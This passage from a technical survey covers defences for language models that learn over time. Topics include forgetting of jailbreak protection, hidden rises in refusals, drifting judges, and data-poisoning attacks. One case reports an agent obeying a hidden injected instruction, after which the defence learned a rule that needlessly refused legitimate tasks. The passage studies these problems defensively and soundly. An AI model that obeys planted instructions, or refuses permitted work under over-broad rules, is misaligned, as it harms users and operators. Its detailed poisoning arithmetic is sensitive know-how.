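
m = log π(safe answer) − log π(unsafe answer),

where π is the probability the current model gives to an answer. A low margin means that the model is close to giving in. COPA picks examples for replay with probability proportional to exp(−m/c), where c controls how strongly it favours the weak spots. With c = 1, an example with a margin of 0 is about 20 times as likely to be chosen as one with a margin of 3. The margins go out of date as the model changes, so COPA recalculates them before each new attack.

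A developer who can't keep old attacks can instead penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for stopping them. This is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. Its loss is

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_k F_k (θ_k − θ*_k)².

Here θ_k is the current value of weight k, θ*_k is its value after the earlier training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_k estimates the weight's importance as the average of (∂ log p(y|x)/∂θ_k)² over the old data. This average is large if a small change in the weight would greatly change the probabilities of the old model's answers.

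Suppose the new data would move a weight from 1 to 3, with a loss of ½(θ − 3)². If λF is 0.1, the best compromise is about 2.8, so the weight moves almost freely. If λF is 9, the compromise is 1.2. Important weights hardly move, which preserves the old protection but also limits what the defence learns about the new attack. In Zhou and Hua's PGD-first test, the penalty raised accuracy on the old attack from 17.1% to 24.4% but lowered accuracy on the new one from 60.2% to 45.2%. It worked much better on the handwritten digits, where accuracy on the old attack was 94.8% with the penalty and 2.6% without it. Wang and colleagues tested it on nine attacks as a comparison for their own method, and its final average accuracy was 22.2%. They used very few training pictures, but a result that low suggests the penalty doesn't work well on long and varied sequences. It also requires storing two extra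 numbers for every weight.

Another approach lets the weights move but limits how far the model's answers may move from those of an earlier version:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + β E[D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)].

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the new model and the reference model π_ref give every answer the same probability, and β sets the strength of the limit. In a related approach, AIR distorts or blends the new pictures and trains the classifier to answer them as its previous version did, so it needs no stored attacks. In the test above, it kept 43.0% accuracy on PGD but scored about eight points lower on FGSM than plain training did. The supervised term in Self-RedTeam, which trains the model to reproduce its original answers to ordinary requests, serves a similar purpose.

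Limiting how far a model can move from a reference model helps preserve the reference model's behaviour. COPA's reference is the model before the first attack in the sequence. Staying close to it helps preserve the original behaviour, but that model had not yet learned to resist any of the nine attacks, so protection against the earlier ones has to come from replay. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) also combines replay with a penalty on moving away from the earlier model. In addition, it restrains repeated updates in one direction, because an attacker who keeps refining one prompt sends the defence a long run of nearly identical examples.

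Finally, a developer can train a separate module for each attack and leave the old ones unchanged. When Wang and colleagues gave every attack its own defence model and plenty of training data, average accuracy after nine attacks was 95.2%. This approach needs more storage and computation, and the system can choose the wrong module for an input. A safety memory has some of the same advantage, because adding a rule leaves the others unchanged unless the system merges them. LoRA does not by itself prevent forgetting. If every update trains the same added weights, training on a later attack can overwrite what those weights learned from an earlier one.

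### How much language-model defences forget

The often-quoted retention figure for AdaptiveGuard, the small guard that trains on unfamiliar messages, is a median F1 score of 85%. Yang and colleagues measured it on 954 plain-language prompts, 314 safe and 640 unsafe, after updating the guard on jailbreaks. The score moved by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. LlamaGuard, updated in the same way, scored 80%. AdaptiveGuard also scored 80% when the researchers retrained all its weights instead of using LoRA.

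About two thirds of the test prompts were unsafe, so if F1 treats unsafe prompts as the ones to find, as is usual for a guard, a guard that blocked every prompt would score 80.3%. The fully retrained version scored 80.0% and stopped every jailbreak, which is roughly what one would expect from a guard that blocks nearly everything. An F1 of 85% is better, but a guard could reach it by catching 80% of unsafe prompts and blocking 16% of safe ones, or by catching 95% and blocking 58%.

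The 85% also doesn't measure whether the guard forgets earlier jailbreaks, because the researchers reset it before each new type of attack. They conclude from a further run without resets that the guard remembers earlier attacks, but as they describe it, they tested the guard on each type right after updating it on that type. In the notation above, they measured R(1,1), R(2,2) and so on, but measuring forgetting requires the last row of the table.

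Sood and colleagues designed COPA with that last row in mind. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on nine kinds of prompt injection in turn and retested it on the earlier ones. COPA's backward transfer, which measures how well protection against earlier attacks lasted, was 0.119 (about 12 percentage points) higher than that of the strongest rival defence in the same sequence. Attack success against COPA also stayed below 6% in three tests with unfamiliar injections. In the hardest test, it was 74% for the undefended model and 25% for SecAlign, a defence trained on a fixed set of attacks. These measures all concern attacks, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. The training reward has the same gap because it gives full marks to any safe response, and only the limit on divergence discourages blanket refusal.

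A developer can also avoid updating in sequence by retraining the initial model on all the accumulated data. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) does this for only two rounds of attack and defence, and still warns that more rounds might cause forgetting. Retraining this way is close to training on all the attacks at once, so the order of attacks should hardly matter, and the main risk comes from what the developer leaves out of the data.

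Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's guard, which is in commercial use, kept its general screening ability over six rounds of updates, though a guard could do that and still become worse at catching one earlier threat.

*MetaDefense* (2025) gives some evidence of how far protection can wear away, though it tests a harsher setting, in which an attacker fine-tunes the model to make it unsafe. Attacks on a plainly fine-tuned model succeeded 41.4% of the time after 20 passes through the training data and 74.3% after 100. Five of the six defences in the comparison also got worse, while the attack success rate against the sixth, the paper's own, stayed below 2.5%. A developer's update doesn't aim to remove protection, so these numbers are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of what an update would do.

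### Refusals, task performance and tone

Ordinary requests can be thought of as the first task a model learns, and one it can forget in later training. Zhou and Hua treat unaltered images as one more item in the training sequence, and suggest that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes partly from forgetting easy, harmless examples. If so, the developer has to replay ordinary requests as well as old attacks, because replaying attacks alone won't help ordinary users.

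Ordinary behaviour can change in several ways, so a single measure of it isn't enough. The tutor may refuse more often, as the retrained guard in *Membrane* did. Attackers can cause such refusals deliberately, but nobody attacked that guard. The tutor may also agree to help but give worse answers, for example by explaining *Macbeth* more vaguely to avoid anything like an essay. A refusal count wouldn't detect that, so the developer has to grade the answers too.

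Changes in tone are harder to catch. After an update, the tutor might answer a teacher's question correctly but open with a warning about plagiarism, which a check for refusals or errors would miss. A judge's overall preference, such as the conversation win rate that Liu and colleagues used, would reflect some of these changes but wouldn't show whether an answer was colder or less accurate. A more informative test would give the old and new versions the same ordinary requests and have people compare the answers for warnings, length and friendliness without knowing which version wrote each one. Studies of learning defences seldom do this, so there is little evidence about how often tone changes.

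All of these changes can fall mainly on one group of users. Ming and colleagues found that their guard tended to err in one direction when it met an unfamiliar threat, either blocking too much or missing too much. A change concentrated like this can disappear in an average. If group g sends a share w_g of all requests and its refusal rate changes by Δ_g, the overall rate changes by

Δ = Σ_g w_g Δ_g.

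Suppose that 2,500 of the million daily requests in the illustrative service come from teachers, and an update raises the refusal rate for teachers from 2% to 42%. The 1,000 extra refusals a day raise the overall rate by 0.1 percentage points. The service accepts any update that adds no more than 0.1 points, so it would accept this one, even though teachers would find the tutor almost unusable. The overall rate would even fall if the refusal rate for everyone else dropped by 0.15 points at the same time.

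A larger random sample is an inefficient way to find this increase in refusals. Among 1,000 random requests, only two or three would come from teachers. A separate set of 200 teachers' requests would show refusals rising from about 4 to about 84. But the developer has to think of teachers as a group beforehand, which is easier for a homework tutor than for a general assistant.

The average over repeated runs can mislead in the same way. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) studied agents that keep written lessons from their own experience, and found that average performance could improve while a few runs had severe losses of ability. A wrong or over-general lesson, once stored, kept affecting later decisions. An operator deploys only one run, and the average doesn't show whether that run is one of those with severe losses.

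### When the standard of judgement changes too

The tests discussed so far stay the same. In many learning systems, the judge or scoring model that selects updates also changes, so even a complete record of updates and scores can fail to show a decline. Chen and colleagues raise this problem in their October 2026 survey. A higher score may mean only that the criterion for choosing updates has changed.

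In an invented example, people label 1,000 requests to the tutor as harmless. The first version of the tutor refuses 20 of them, and the first judge also classifies all 1,000 as harmless, so the false refusal rate is 2%. The developer then updates the tutor several times and retrains the judge on the tutor's recent decisions. The fifth version of the tutor refuses 80 of the same requests, but the retrained judge classifies 65 of those as harmful, so it counts only 15 false refusals among the 935 requests it still classifies as harmless.

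| | First version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| False refusal rate according to the current judge | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| False refusal rate according to the original labels | 2.0% | 8.0% |

The measured rate has improved even though the real rate has quadrupled. This can happen without an attack. The judge was trained on the tutor's mistakes and then approved more of the same kind.

Chen and colleagues recommend keeping a version history of the judge as well as the agent, along with a record of rejected updates. They also propose running a fixed set of safety tests throughout and measuring boundary drift,

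BD_t = d(b(A_0), b(A_t)),

where b(A_t) lists the agent's decisions on the fixed tests after t updates and d measures how much two lists differ. If d is the share of decisions that changed, and the tutor's fifth version still refuses the 20 requests that the first one refused, BD is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. The measure doesn't indicate whether a change is good or bad. Someone has to compare the changed decisions with the labels, which in this example would show 60 new mistakes.

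Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, suggest rescoring saved versions of a system against one fixed reference, which distinguishes changes in the system from changes in its judge. They also warn that a fixed reference may miss new kinds of failure. The tutor's 1,000 requests won't expose problems with a subject that pupils started asking about last week. A developer can add new tests each month, but should report their results separately and keep the original set intact. The original set should also stay out of training, or the tutor may learn its answers.

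The survey's main example of a changing judge, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), already includes a safeguard of this kind. Agents and their evaluators develop together, but each evaluator stays fixed between checkpoints. At a checkpoint, a challenger can replace the current evaluator only after the two are compared on a fixed set of held-out examples with objective or human labels.

A fixed judge can still be unreliable. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, the check used to select updates agreed with later results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. Making acceptance stricter cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%, and the system got no better at telling good updates from bad.

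Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown how often systems drift without an attacker. *SEABench* (2026) offers some evidence that such drift can happen. Agents that changed themselves through experience completed more tasks than unchanged ones in all but one of the settings tested, but they also had more safety failures. Only the changed agents failed in 514 test cases, compared with 242 in which only the unchanged ones failed. The benchmark deliberately puts agents under pressure to satisfy users, so these figures don't measure how often failures occur in everyday use. They do show why the old safety tests should be run again even when task scores rise.

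## How attackers can shape what a defence learns

A learning defence takes much of its training data from the people it is meant to stop. Attackers can exploit this through poisoning, which means supplying data chosen to make the defence learn something wrong. They don't need access to its weights or memory, because it learns from whatever users and outsiders send it.

Poisoning can aim to make the defence miss attacks it should stop (an integrity attack) or refuse legitimate use (an availability attack). For example, a pupil could attack the integrity of the homework tutor's guard by getting it to accept requests for finished essays as normal. Getting it to block every teacher would be an attack on its availability, even if the pupil never obtained an essay.

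Attackers can also gain, though less obviously, from needless refusals, because operators may switch off a defence that keeps blocking ordinary work. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes attackers who send masses of nonsense to cause so many false alarms that the operator turns the system off.

### Making a spam filter block ordinary mail

Some early availability attacks targeted spam filters. In an example from Müller and colleagues, misleading mail made a filter useless. Kloft and Laskov also cite a 2008 study by Blaine Nelson and colleagues as one demonstration that attacks on spam filters work.

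An attacker can cause a naive Bayes spam filter to block legitimate mail by sending spam full of everyday words. In an example with invented numbers, the word "Tuesday" appears in 10% of legitimate mail and in 10 of the 1,000 spam messages in the training set. Because the word is ten times as common in legitimate mail, the filter treats it as a sign that a message is harmless. An attacker then sends 200 messages containing "Tuesday" and other everyday words, and the recipients correctly mark them as spam. "Tuesday" now appears in 210 of 1,200 spam messages, or 17.5%, so the filter treats it as a sign of spam. The same happens with the other everyday words, and the filter may now block a legitimate note about a meeting on Tuesday.

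Every label in this example is correct. In an availability attack, the attacker pads spam with innocent words so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. The spammers that Dalvi and colleagues modelled also padded their messages with innocent words, but only to get past the filter, and any effect on what it learned was a side effect.

### How far an attacker can move an anomaly detector

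Kloft and Laskov worked out how much data an integrity attack needs. They studied a simple anomaly detector that turns each web request into a list of numbers and averages the n requests it has learned from to get a centre, c. The detector flags any request x that lies further than a fixed radius r from c, and it keeps learning from the requests it accepts.

The attacker wants to get a malicious request A accepted, but A lies outside the radius. The attacker can't alter existing data, only send new requests, and these have to be accepted if they are to have any effect. The best choice is a request at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of A:

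x = c + r a,

where a is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the centre towards A. Once the detector has learned from x, its centre has moved slightly towards A, and the attacker can place the next request slightly further out.

How fast the centre moves depends on how the detector treats old data. Suppose first that it gives each new request a fixed weight of 1/n, so that old data gradually fade. The update is

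c′ = c + (x − c)/n = c + (r/n) a.

Each accepted request moves the centre by 1/n of the radius. After i requests, the displacement measured in radii is therefore

D = i/n.

Now suppose that the detector keeps its whole history. The attacker's first request is one of n + 1, the second is one of n + 2, and so on, so each has less influence than the one before:

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

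The inequality holds because each fraction 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/t between n + k − 1 and n + k, and those areas add up to the logarithm. Solving for i gives the least number of requests the attacker needs, n(e^D − 1). With n = 1,000, the two cases compare as follows:

| Distance the centre must move | Requests needed if old data fade | Requests needed against a full history (at least) |
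|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | about 197 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | about 1,720 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | about 19,100 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | about 147,400 |

Keeping the full history greatly increases the number of requests an attacker needs to reach a distant target, but hardly increases it for a close one. The first row matters because Kloft and Laskov found that 20 kinds of real web exploit lay only about 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. At those distances, keeping the full history would increase the number of requests needed by less than 10%. It would also make the detector ever slower to adjust to changes in legitimate traffic, and adjusting to those changes is usually the reason for letting it learn.

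Choosing more carefully which old data to drop didn't solve the problem. Kloft and Laskov tried replacing the stored request most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety. In simulations, the displacement still grew in proportion to the number of requests, and it grew faster when each request had more features. In a test with 250 real web requests as training data, all 20 exploits got through by the time the attacker had replaced 35% of the stored requests, and some got through much sooner.

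### Attackers who supply only part of the traffic

The derivation so far assumes that every new request comes from the attacker. In practice, legitimate requests keep arriving and pull the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the traffic, and assume that legitimate requests average out at the original centre. The expected change in displacement with each request is then

[ν − (1 − ν)D]/n.

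The attacker's push, ν, stays the same, while the pull of legitimate traffic, (1 − ν)D, grows with the displacement. They balance when

D = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move the centre at most about 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it three radii, the attacker would need to supply 75% of the traffic.

By this formula, an attacker using one of the 20 web exploits must supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack with one that should have needed 15.2%. It failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

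If the illustrative service learned from all its traffic, an attacker would have to add about 176,000 requests a day to the million legitimate ones to supply 15% of the data. That would be costly and easy to notice. SED lacks this protection because it writes rules only after episodes that its judge labels harmful, so legitimate requests don't dilute the attacker's data. Attackers can therefore supply most of what it learns from while sending a tiny share of the traffic.

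The formula also assumes that the detector keeps accepting every legitimate request. As the centre moves, some legitimate requests fall outside the radius. The detector stops learning from them, so they no longer pull the centre back and the attacker can move it faster.

Kloft and Laskov's safeguard is to watch the false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that the detector flags. When it exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe version and suspends learning. As long as the operator enforces the limit, the expected displacement stays at or below

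[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

For an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a limit of 0.5%, this comes to about 0.058 radii, only slightly more than the 0.053 above. In their tests on web traffic, a limit of 0.5% was high enough that small disturbances didn't trigger it. They suggest letting the detector learn from new data only once there is enough of it to estimate the false positive rate reliably, for example after 24 hours.

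While the updates are suspended, the old version stays in place and can't learn about new attacks, so an attacker with a new trick might set off the alarm on purpose.

### Screening the data a classifier learns from

In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied classifiers that adjust their weights after every labelled example. The attacker knew the whole stream of 400 examples in advance and could alter a limited number of them. In tests on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and spam, attackers who took the order of the examples into account did more damage than those who ignored it or only reversed labels.

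The best time to attack depended on the step size, which sets how far one example moves the classifier. If the step size stayed constant or shrank slowly, and only the final classifier mattered, the strongest attacks changed examples near the end of the stream. If the step size shrank quickly, the strongest attacks changed examples near the beginning, and classifiers trained this way were the most vulnerable.

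This seems to conflict with Kloft and Laskov's result, since a detector that keeps its full history also takes smaller and smaller steps. The results probably differ because the two learners start differently. The detector begins with n clean requests, so even the attacker's first request has a weight of only 1/(n + 1). Wang and Chaudhuri's classifiers took their largest steps at the start of the stream, when the attacker could already interfere. Shrinking steps therefore seem to protect a learner only if its early data are trustworthy. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend averaging successive versions of the classifier so that a few examples cannot dominate, but they did not test this.

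An operator can also screen examples before the classifier learns from them. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analysed four ways of doing so:

- Reject examples whose numbers are too large overall.
- Let a trusted person or program assign the labels.
- Reject examples too far from the average of their class.
- Reject examples too far from their class average along the line that joins the averages of the two classes.

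The last method, called Slab, accepts an example x with label y only if

|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)| ≤ τ,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two classes, μ_y is the average for the example's own label, and τ is the limit. An example can be unusual in other ways, but not in the direction that separates the classes.

Limiting the overall size was always a weak defence. The number of poisoned examples needed to bring the classifier within a distance ε of the attacker's target grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so a close match takes only slightly more examples than a rough one. Slab did best in the tests, and could stop the attacks while accepting 70–80% of the clean examples. But both methods that use class averages need a clean set of examples to calculate them from, which a new service may not have.

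The proofs show that trusted labels can stop an attacker from reaching some targets, but that others remain easy to reach with correctly labelled examples. The spam filter learned from such examples to treat the word "Tuesday" as a sign of spam.

Very strict screening also increases errors, because it removes clean examples that would have corrected the classifier. Errors were usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean data.

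The damage also depended on how hard the classifier's task was. With 10% of the stream poisoned, a classifier for breast cancer data with only nine features recovered quickly. On film reviews, poisoning against weak defences caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. A classifier can learn nearly the whole rule from each clean example in an easy task, but only a small part of it in a hard one. Telling jailbreaks from ordinary requests is probably harder than either task, which is a reason for concern about guard models. But both studies tested only simple linear classifiers, so their numbers may not apply to guard models.

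### How one real attack made SED refuse legitimate work

In November 2026, Noor and Jiang tested whether an attacker could poison SED without touching its memory. In a simulated workplace chat, they had an agent read content containing a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent obeyed. SED's judge correctly labelled the episode harmful, and SED wrote a rule to prevent a repeat.

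SED wrote a rule that treated adding people as unsafe in general. With a good rule, the agent would have ignored requests to add people only when they came from untrusted content. The tutor would make a similar mistake if it refused essay help to all teachers because one person had pretended to be a teacher.

Noor and Jiang then froze SED's memory and gave the agent five legitimate tasks, such as inviting a colleague or adding several people to a channel. They repeated the experiment ten times and also ran it with SED memories that lacked the poisoned episode.

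| Measure | Without the poisoned episode | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership tasks completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Runs with at least one needless refusal | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

The memories used for comparison were built from a different, ordinary prompt injection, so the refusals came from this particular episode and not from the mere fact that SED had rules.

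The original protection still worked with the poisoned memory, and the test injection failed in all 60 trials. An operator who judged the new rule by whether it stopped attacks would have seen nothing wrong with it.

The agent completed 36% of the legitimate tasks in the first batch of ten runs (confidence interval 24–50%) and 52% in the second (38–65%). The intervals overlap, and outputs varied between runs even at the most predictable setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain. However, all 20 poisoned runs included at least one needless refusal.

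One poisoned episode was enough to produce the broad rule, and adding more did not broaden it further. As the system handled more legitimate requests, its success rate recovered to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory and the agent still had trouble with requests to add several people at once. An operator therefore can't rely on ordinary use to correct such a rule.

### Where the attack fails

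SED learns only when the agent obeys the hidden instruction. The agent in the main experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, obeyed 15 of 16 test injections without a defence, and gpt-oss-120b obeyed 13 of 16. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 obeyed none, so the attack could not start against them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also resisted all 16 injections in a separate test. The attack is therefore limited to agents that obey injections, which are also the agents that most need a learning defence.

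With gpt-oss-120b, the poisoning worked, but its effect was weaker and more variable because SED sometimes wrote a suitably narrow rule. The outcome therefore depends partly on how a language model happens to word one rule.

Noor and Jiang also tried five ways of making SED's protection weaker:

- carrying the attacker's own instructions into a stored rule
- crowding a useful rule out with many other memories
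- getting SED to merge related rules into an unsafe one
- deceiving the judge with false records of harm
- spreading a harmful action over several innocent-looking steps

All five failed. SED described the attack in its own words instead of copying the instructions, and the useful rule still ranked highly when the system searched its memory. The judge relied on what the agent had done and ignored unsupported claims in the text it had read.

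These results suggest that SED is easier to make too strict than too lenient, but some of the tests were small. The judge faced only ten false records and three divided attacks. Even if each false record had a one-in-four chance of deceiving the judge, all ten would fail about once in 18 tries. Noor and Jiang also used a single model as judge and rule writer throughout, and a weaker one might be easier to mislead.

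### Learning from false alarms

SED can write the same kind of over-broad rule with no attacker present. Besides the false alarms described earlier, Noor and Jiang saw the judge mark a legitimate record update, and occasionally an ordinary invitation, as harmful.

Even infrequent false alarms can matter, because the proportion of false lessons rises as the agent improves. Suppose a system handles 10,000 episodes, 100 of them attacks, and the judge catches every successful attack but wrongly labels 1% of the legitimate episodes harmful. The judge will raise 99 false alarms however few of the attacks succeed.

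| Agent | Successful attacks | False alarms | False lessons as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys half the attacks | 50 | 99 | 66% |
| Obeys 5% of the attacks | 5 | 99 | 95% |

These invented numbers show that a resistant agent can escape Noor and Jiang's attack and still end up with a memory made mostly of mistakes. It also has less need for new rules, so its operator could reasonably ask for a second opinion before accepting any.

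### Keeping a new rule narrow

Noor and Jiang tested two remedies, both applied when SED writes a rule. The first borrows Membrane's idea of learning from pairs. SED's rule writer receives the harmful episode along with a similar legitimate one, such as a user personally asking the agent to add a colleague. Comparing the two should show that the episode was harmful because of where the instruction came from.

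The second remedy is a gate that each proposed rule must pass before it enters the memory:

1. A language model writes eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action, covering several variations. It works only from the rule and the attack, and never sees the tasks used in the final test.
2. A program checks whether the rule forbids actions such as adding or inviting people without considering who asked. A language model also judges whether the rule would block the eight requests.
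3. If either check finds the rule too broad, the rule writer tries to narrow it, at most twice.
4. The gate accepts the narrowed rule if it still detects the original attack and no longer looks too broad. If no version passes, the gate keeps the narrowest one that detects the attack and records the case.

Both remedies helped, and the injection still failed in all 60 trials with each.

| Version of SED | Legitimate tasks completed, Nemotron | Nemotron runs with a needless refusal | Legitimate tasks completed, gpt-oss-120b |
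|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 52% | 10 of 10 | 44% |
| With a paired legitimate example | 82% | 7 of 10 | 72% |
| With the gate | 88% | 5 of 10 | 60% |

The gate did slightly better on Nemotron, but the paired example did better on gpt-oss-120b, so neither is clearly superior. The gpt-oss-120b figures cover only the two tasks the model could do reliably when there was no poisoning.

The gate is more practical because nobody has to supply the legitimate example by hand. Its eight requests also cover more variations than a single example. Nemotron could add several people at once in 8 of 10 runs with the gate, compared with 3 of 10 with the paired example.

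The gate's records help explain why every poisoned run had gone wrong. In ten runs, SED proposed 25 rules, and 15 of them already took account of who had asked. The other ten, an average of one per run, were too broad, and the gate narrowed nine of them. Most of SED's rules were sound, but a single overly broad one could block legitimate work.

A gate that examines only a rule's wording can't stop an agent from applying a good rule too cautiously. Noor and Jiang suggest also testing how a rule changes the agent's behaviour before storing it permanently. The gate's fallback is debatable too. It stores a rule even when its check shows the rule is too broad, which favours security over legitimate use. An operator might prefer to hold such a rule for a person to review.

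Membrane's own poisoning test gives some idea of how well paired learning works in a defence built around it. *Membrane* describes its memory as stable under poisoning because the attack success rate changed by less than one percentage point. Noor and Jiang's fuller figures show that, at a poisoning rate of 20%, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 2.5%, while the false refusal rate rose from 10.8% to 15.4%.

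The memory was stable in only one respect. In the illustrative service, a rise of 4.6 percentage points would mean refusing about 46,000 more legitimate requests a day. The test sent HarmBench's requests to a language model rather than an agent with tools, so its results aren't directly comparable with SED's, but both defences lost more availability than protection.

### Poisoning that raises no false alarms

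That pattern isn't universal. Huang and colleagues could push a retrained guard towards blocking too much or too little, and *WAPP* (2026) describes a web security case in which poisoning weakened protection without causing any needless blocking.

WAPP generates firewall rules by learning from live traffic what legitimate entries in each field of a web form look like, including which characters they contain. The rules block everything else. Its developers first tested this kind of learning without protection against poisoning. They added malicious requests to the training data, using ones that an existing firewall had let through, then tested the resulting rules against ten attacks.

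These are the results for the username field of a practice website, where each training set contained 990 legitimate requests:

| Share of training data poisoned | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 50% |
| 1% or more | 100% |

A malicious share of 0.5% meant only about five malicious requests in the training data. To manipulate the anomaly detector that Kloft and Laskov studied, an attacker needed to control at least 5.5% of the traffic, because the detector averaged the attacker's data with everybody else's. A list of permitted characters involves no averaging unless its designer adds it, so a few requests containing a dangerous character can be enough to add that character to the list.

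The rules blocked none of the legitimate test entries at any level of poisoning. The main test used only 15 such entries, which is too few to rule out a small increase in false positives. A preliminary test used 200 and also found none, although eight malicious requests among 800 legitimate ones were enough to let 90% of attacks through.

Kloft and Laskov's detector has a fixed radius, so moving its centre towards an attack eventually leaves some legitimate requests outside. Poisoning a list of permitted characters only adds to the list, so it still allows every request it allowed before. An alarm based on false positives can therefore detect the first kind of poisoning but not the second. Such an alarm should also miss poisoning of Membrane's descriptions of what to allow, because making one broader can only let more requests through. To detect this kind of poisoning, the operator has to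 keep testing the updated defence against known attacks.

*WAPP* also tests a filter that decides which traffic to learn from. By default, it ignores requests that the existing firewall flagged or the website rejected. It also requires at least 50 observations from 50 different internet addresses over at least 12 hours, so one person can't quickly teach it a new pattern. The most effective measure was a frequency rule, which permits a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the entries for that field.

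With the filter, no attacks got through even when 10% of the training data was poisoned. But the resulting rules blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and all 15 legitimate comments. Ordinary punctuation appears in too few inputs to meet a 90% requirement. In one collection, only 47% of comments contained a comma, so the rule blocked harmless sentences that had one.

The filter worked better on a more structured set of artificial data, with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests. The filter cut the share of attacks that got through from 35% to 9%, and the rules blocked 2.2% of legitimate requests. That set contained no free text with varied punctuation, so it left out the cases where the filter does the most harm.

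Lowering the frequency requirement helps legitimate users but makes poisoning easier. In a test of the username field without poisoning, the rule stopped all 13 real attacks at requirements of both 90% and 10%, but it blocked 28 of 43 legitimate names at 90% and none at 10%. In another of the study's tests, an adaptive attacker spread requests over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours, and got a dangerous character into up to half of the entries for a field. That share was well short of 90% but would have easily met a 10% requirement.

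## How fast a defence should learn

A defence that learns slowly stays vulnerable to each new attack for longer, but one that learns quickly reacts to flukes and mislabelled requests, and attackers can shift it further by planting data. A very simple model shows what the best speed depends on.

### Lag and noise

Suppose the homework tutor's guard has a single setting, such as how suspicious a message must look before the guard blocks it. Pupils write subtler messages over time, so the right setting moves by d each day. Every evening the developer estimates the right setting from that day's messages. The estimate is correct on average, but its random error has variance σ². The developer then moves the setting a fraction η of the way to the estimate, where η is called the step size.

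The guard trails the moving target. If the gap between them is g, an update closes a fraction η of it on average, and the day's drift then adds d. The gap stops changing when ηg = d, so the steady lag is d/η.

The guard also absorbs part of each estimate's random error. An update keeps a fraction 1 − η of the random error already in the setting and adds a fraction η of the new one. In the long run the variance V therefore satisfies

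V = (1 − η)²V + η²σ², which gives V = ησ²/(2 − η).

The mean squared error is the lag squared plus this variance:

(d/η)² + ησ²/(2 − η).

With d = 0.01 and σ = 1, three step sizes compare as follows:

| Step size | Lag squared | Noise variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.005 | about 1.0 |
| 0.074 | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The middle value is close to the best one. When the best step is small, it is roughly (2d/σ)^(2/3). It rises with the drift d because a slow guard falls further behind a faster target, and it falls with the noise σ because each estimate is less reliable. The best step would be nearly four times as large if the target moved eight times as fast, and about a quarter of its present size if the typical error of the estimates were eight times as large.

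A rough guess at the best step is good enough, because halving or doubling it raises the error by about 50–60%, which is small compared with the differences in the table. The best step also changes little with the stakes. If a missed attack could empty a bank account, and the developer therefore counts squared lag as eight times as bad as noise, the best step only doubles.

*Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) found the same trade-off for a much broader family of learning methods. When drift is small compared with noise, it recommends starting with large steps and reducing them to the best size for tracking, which gets the learner close to its target sooner. But the steps mustn't keep shrinking towards zero. *Performance Limits of Stochastic Sub-Gradient Learning, Part I* (2015) explains that this removes the noise but eventually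 leaves the learner unable to follow a moving target.

The formula assumes that the errors in the daily estimates are independent, which is optimistic for a learning defence. A judge that misreads one teacher's message will probably misread the next. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) gives a formula for noise whose correlation fades over time. If the correlation between one day's error and the next is 0.5, and halves with each further day, the noise variance at a step size of 0.074 is about 2.7 times as large as with independent errors, and the best step size falls to about 0.05. Observations that share a mistake contain less information than they seem to, so the developer should use a smaller step.

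### When a new attack arrives suddenly

Another assumption in the model is that the right setting moves by the same small amount every day, but a new jailbreak can move it all at once. Suppose it jumps by 1 and then stays put. After k updates, the remaining gap is (1 − η)^k on average. The step size that worked best for steady drift, 0.074, is now much too small, because it takes 30 days to close 90% of the gap. A step size of 0.5 takes four days.

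Average movement is therefore a poor guide to how fast a defence should learn. Khodadadian instead adds up the squares of the movements, so one jump of 1 counts as 1, while a hundred daily movements of 0.01, which cover the same total distance, count as 0.01.

Ideally, the developer would take large steps right after a jump and small ones the rest of the time, but she first has to recognise the jump. In the example, a single estimate is typically off by 1, which is as large as the jump. An average of 16 estimates is typically off by only 0.25, so the jump would stand out, but collecting them takes 16 days. A harmful answer in the logs can be a much clearer signal than one noisy estimate, so a developer who finds such an answer has good reason to act at once.

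### What regret bounds guarantee

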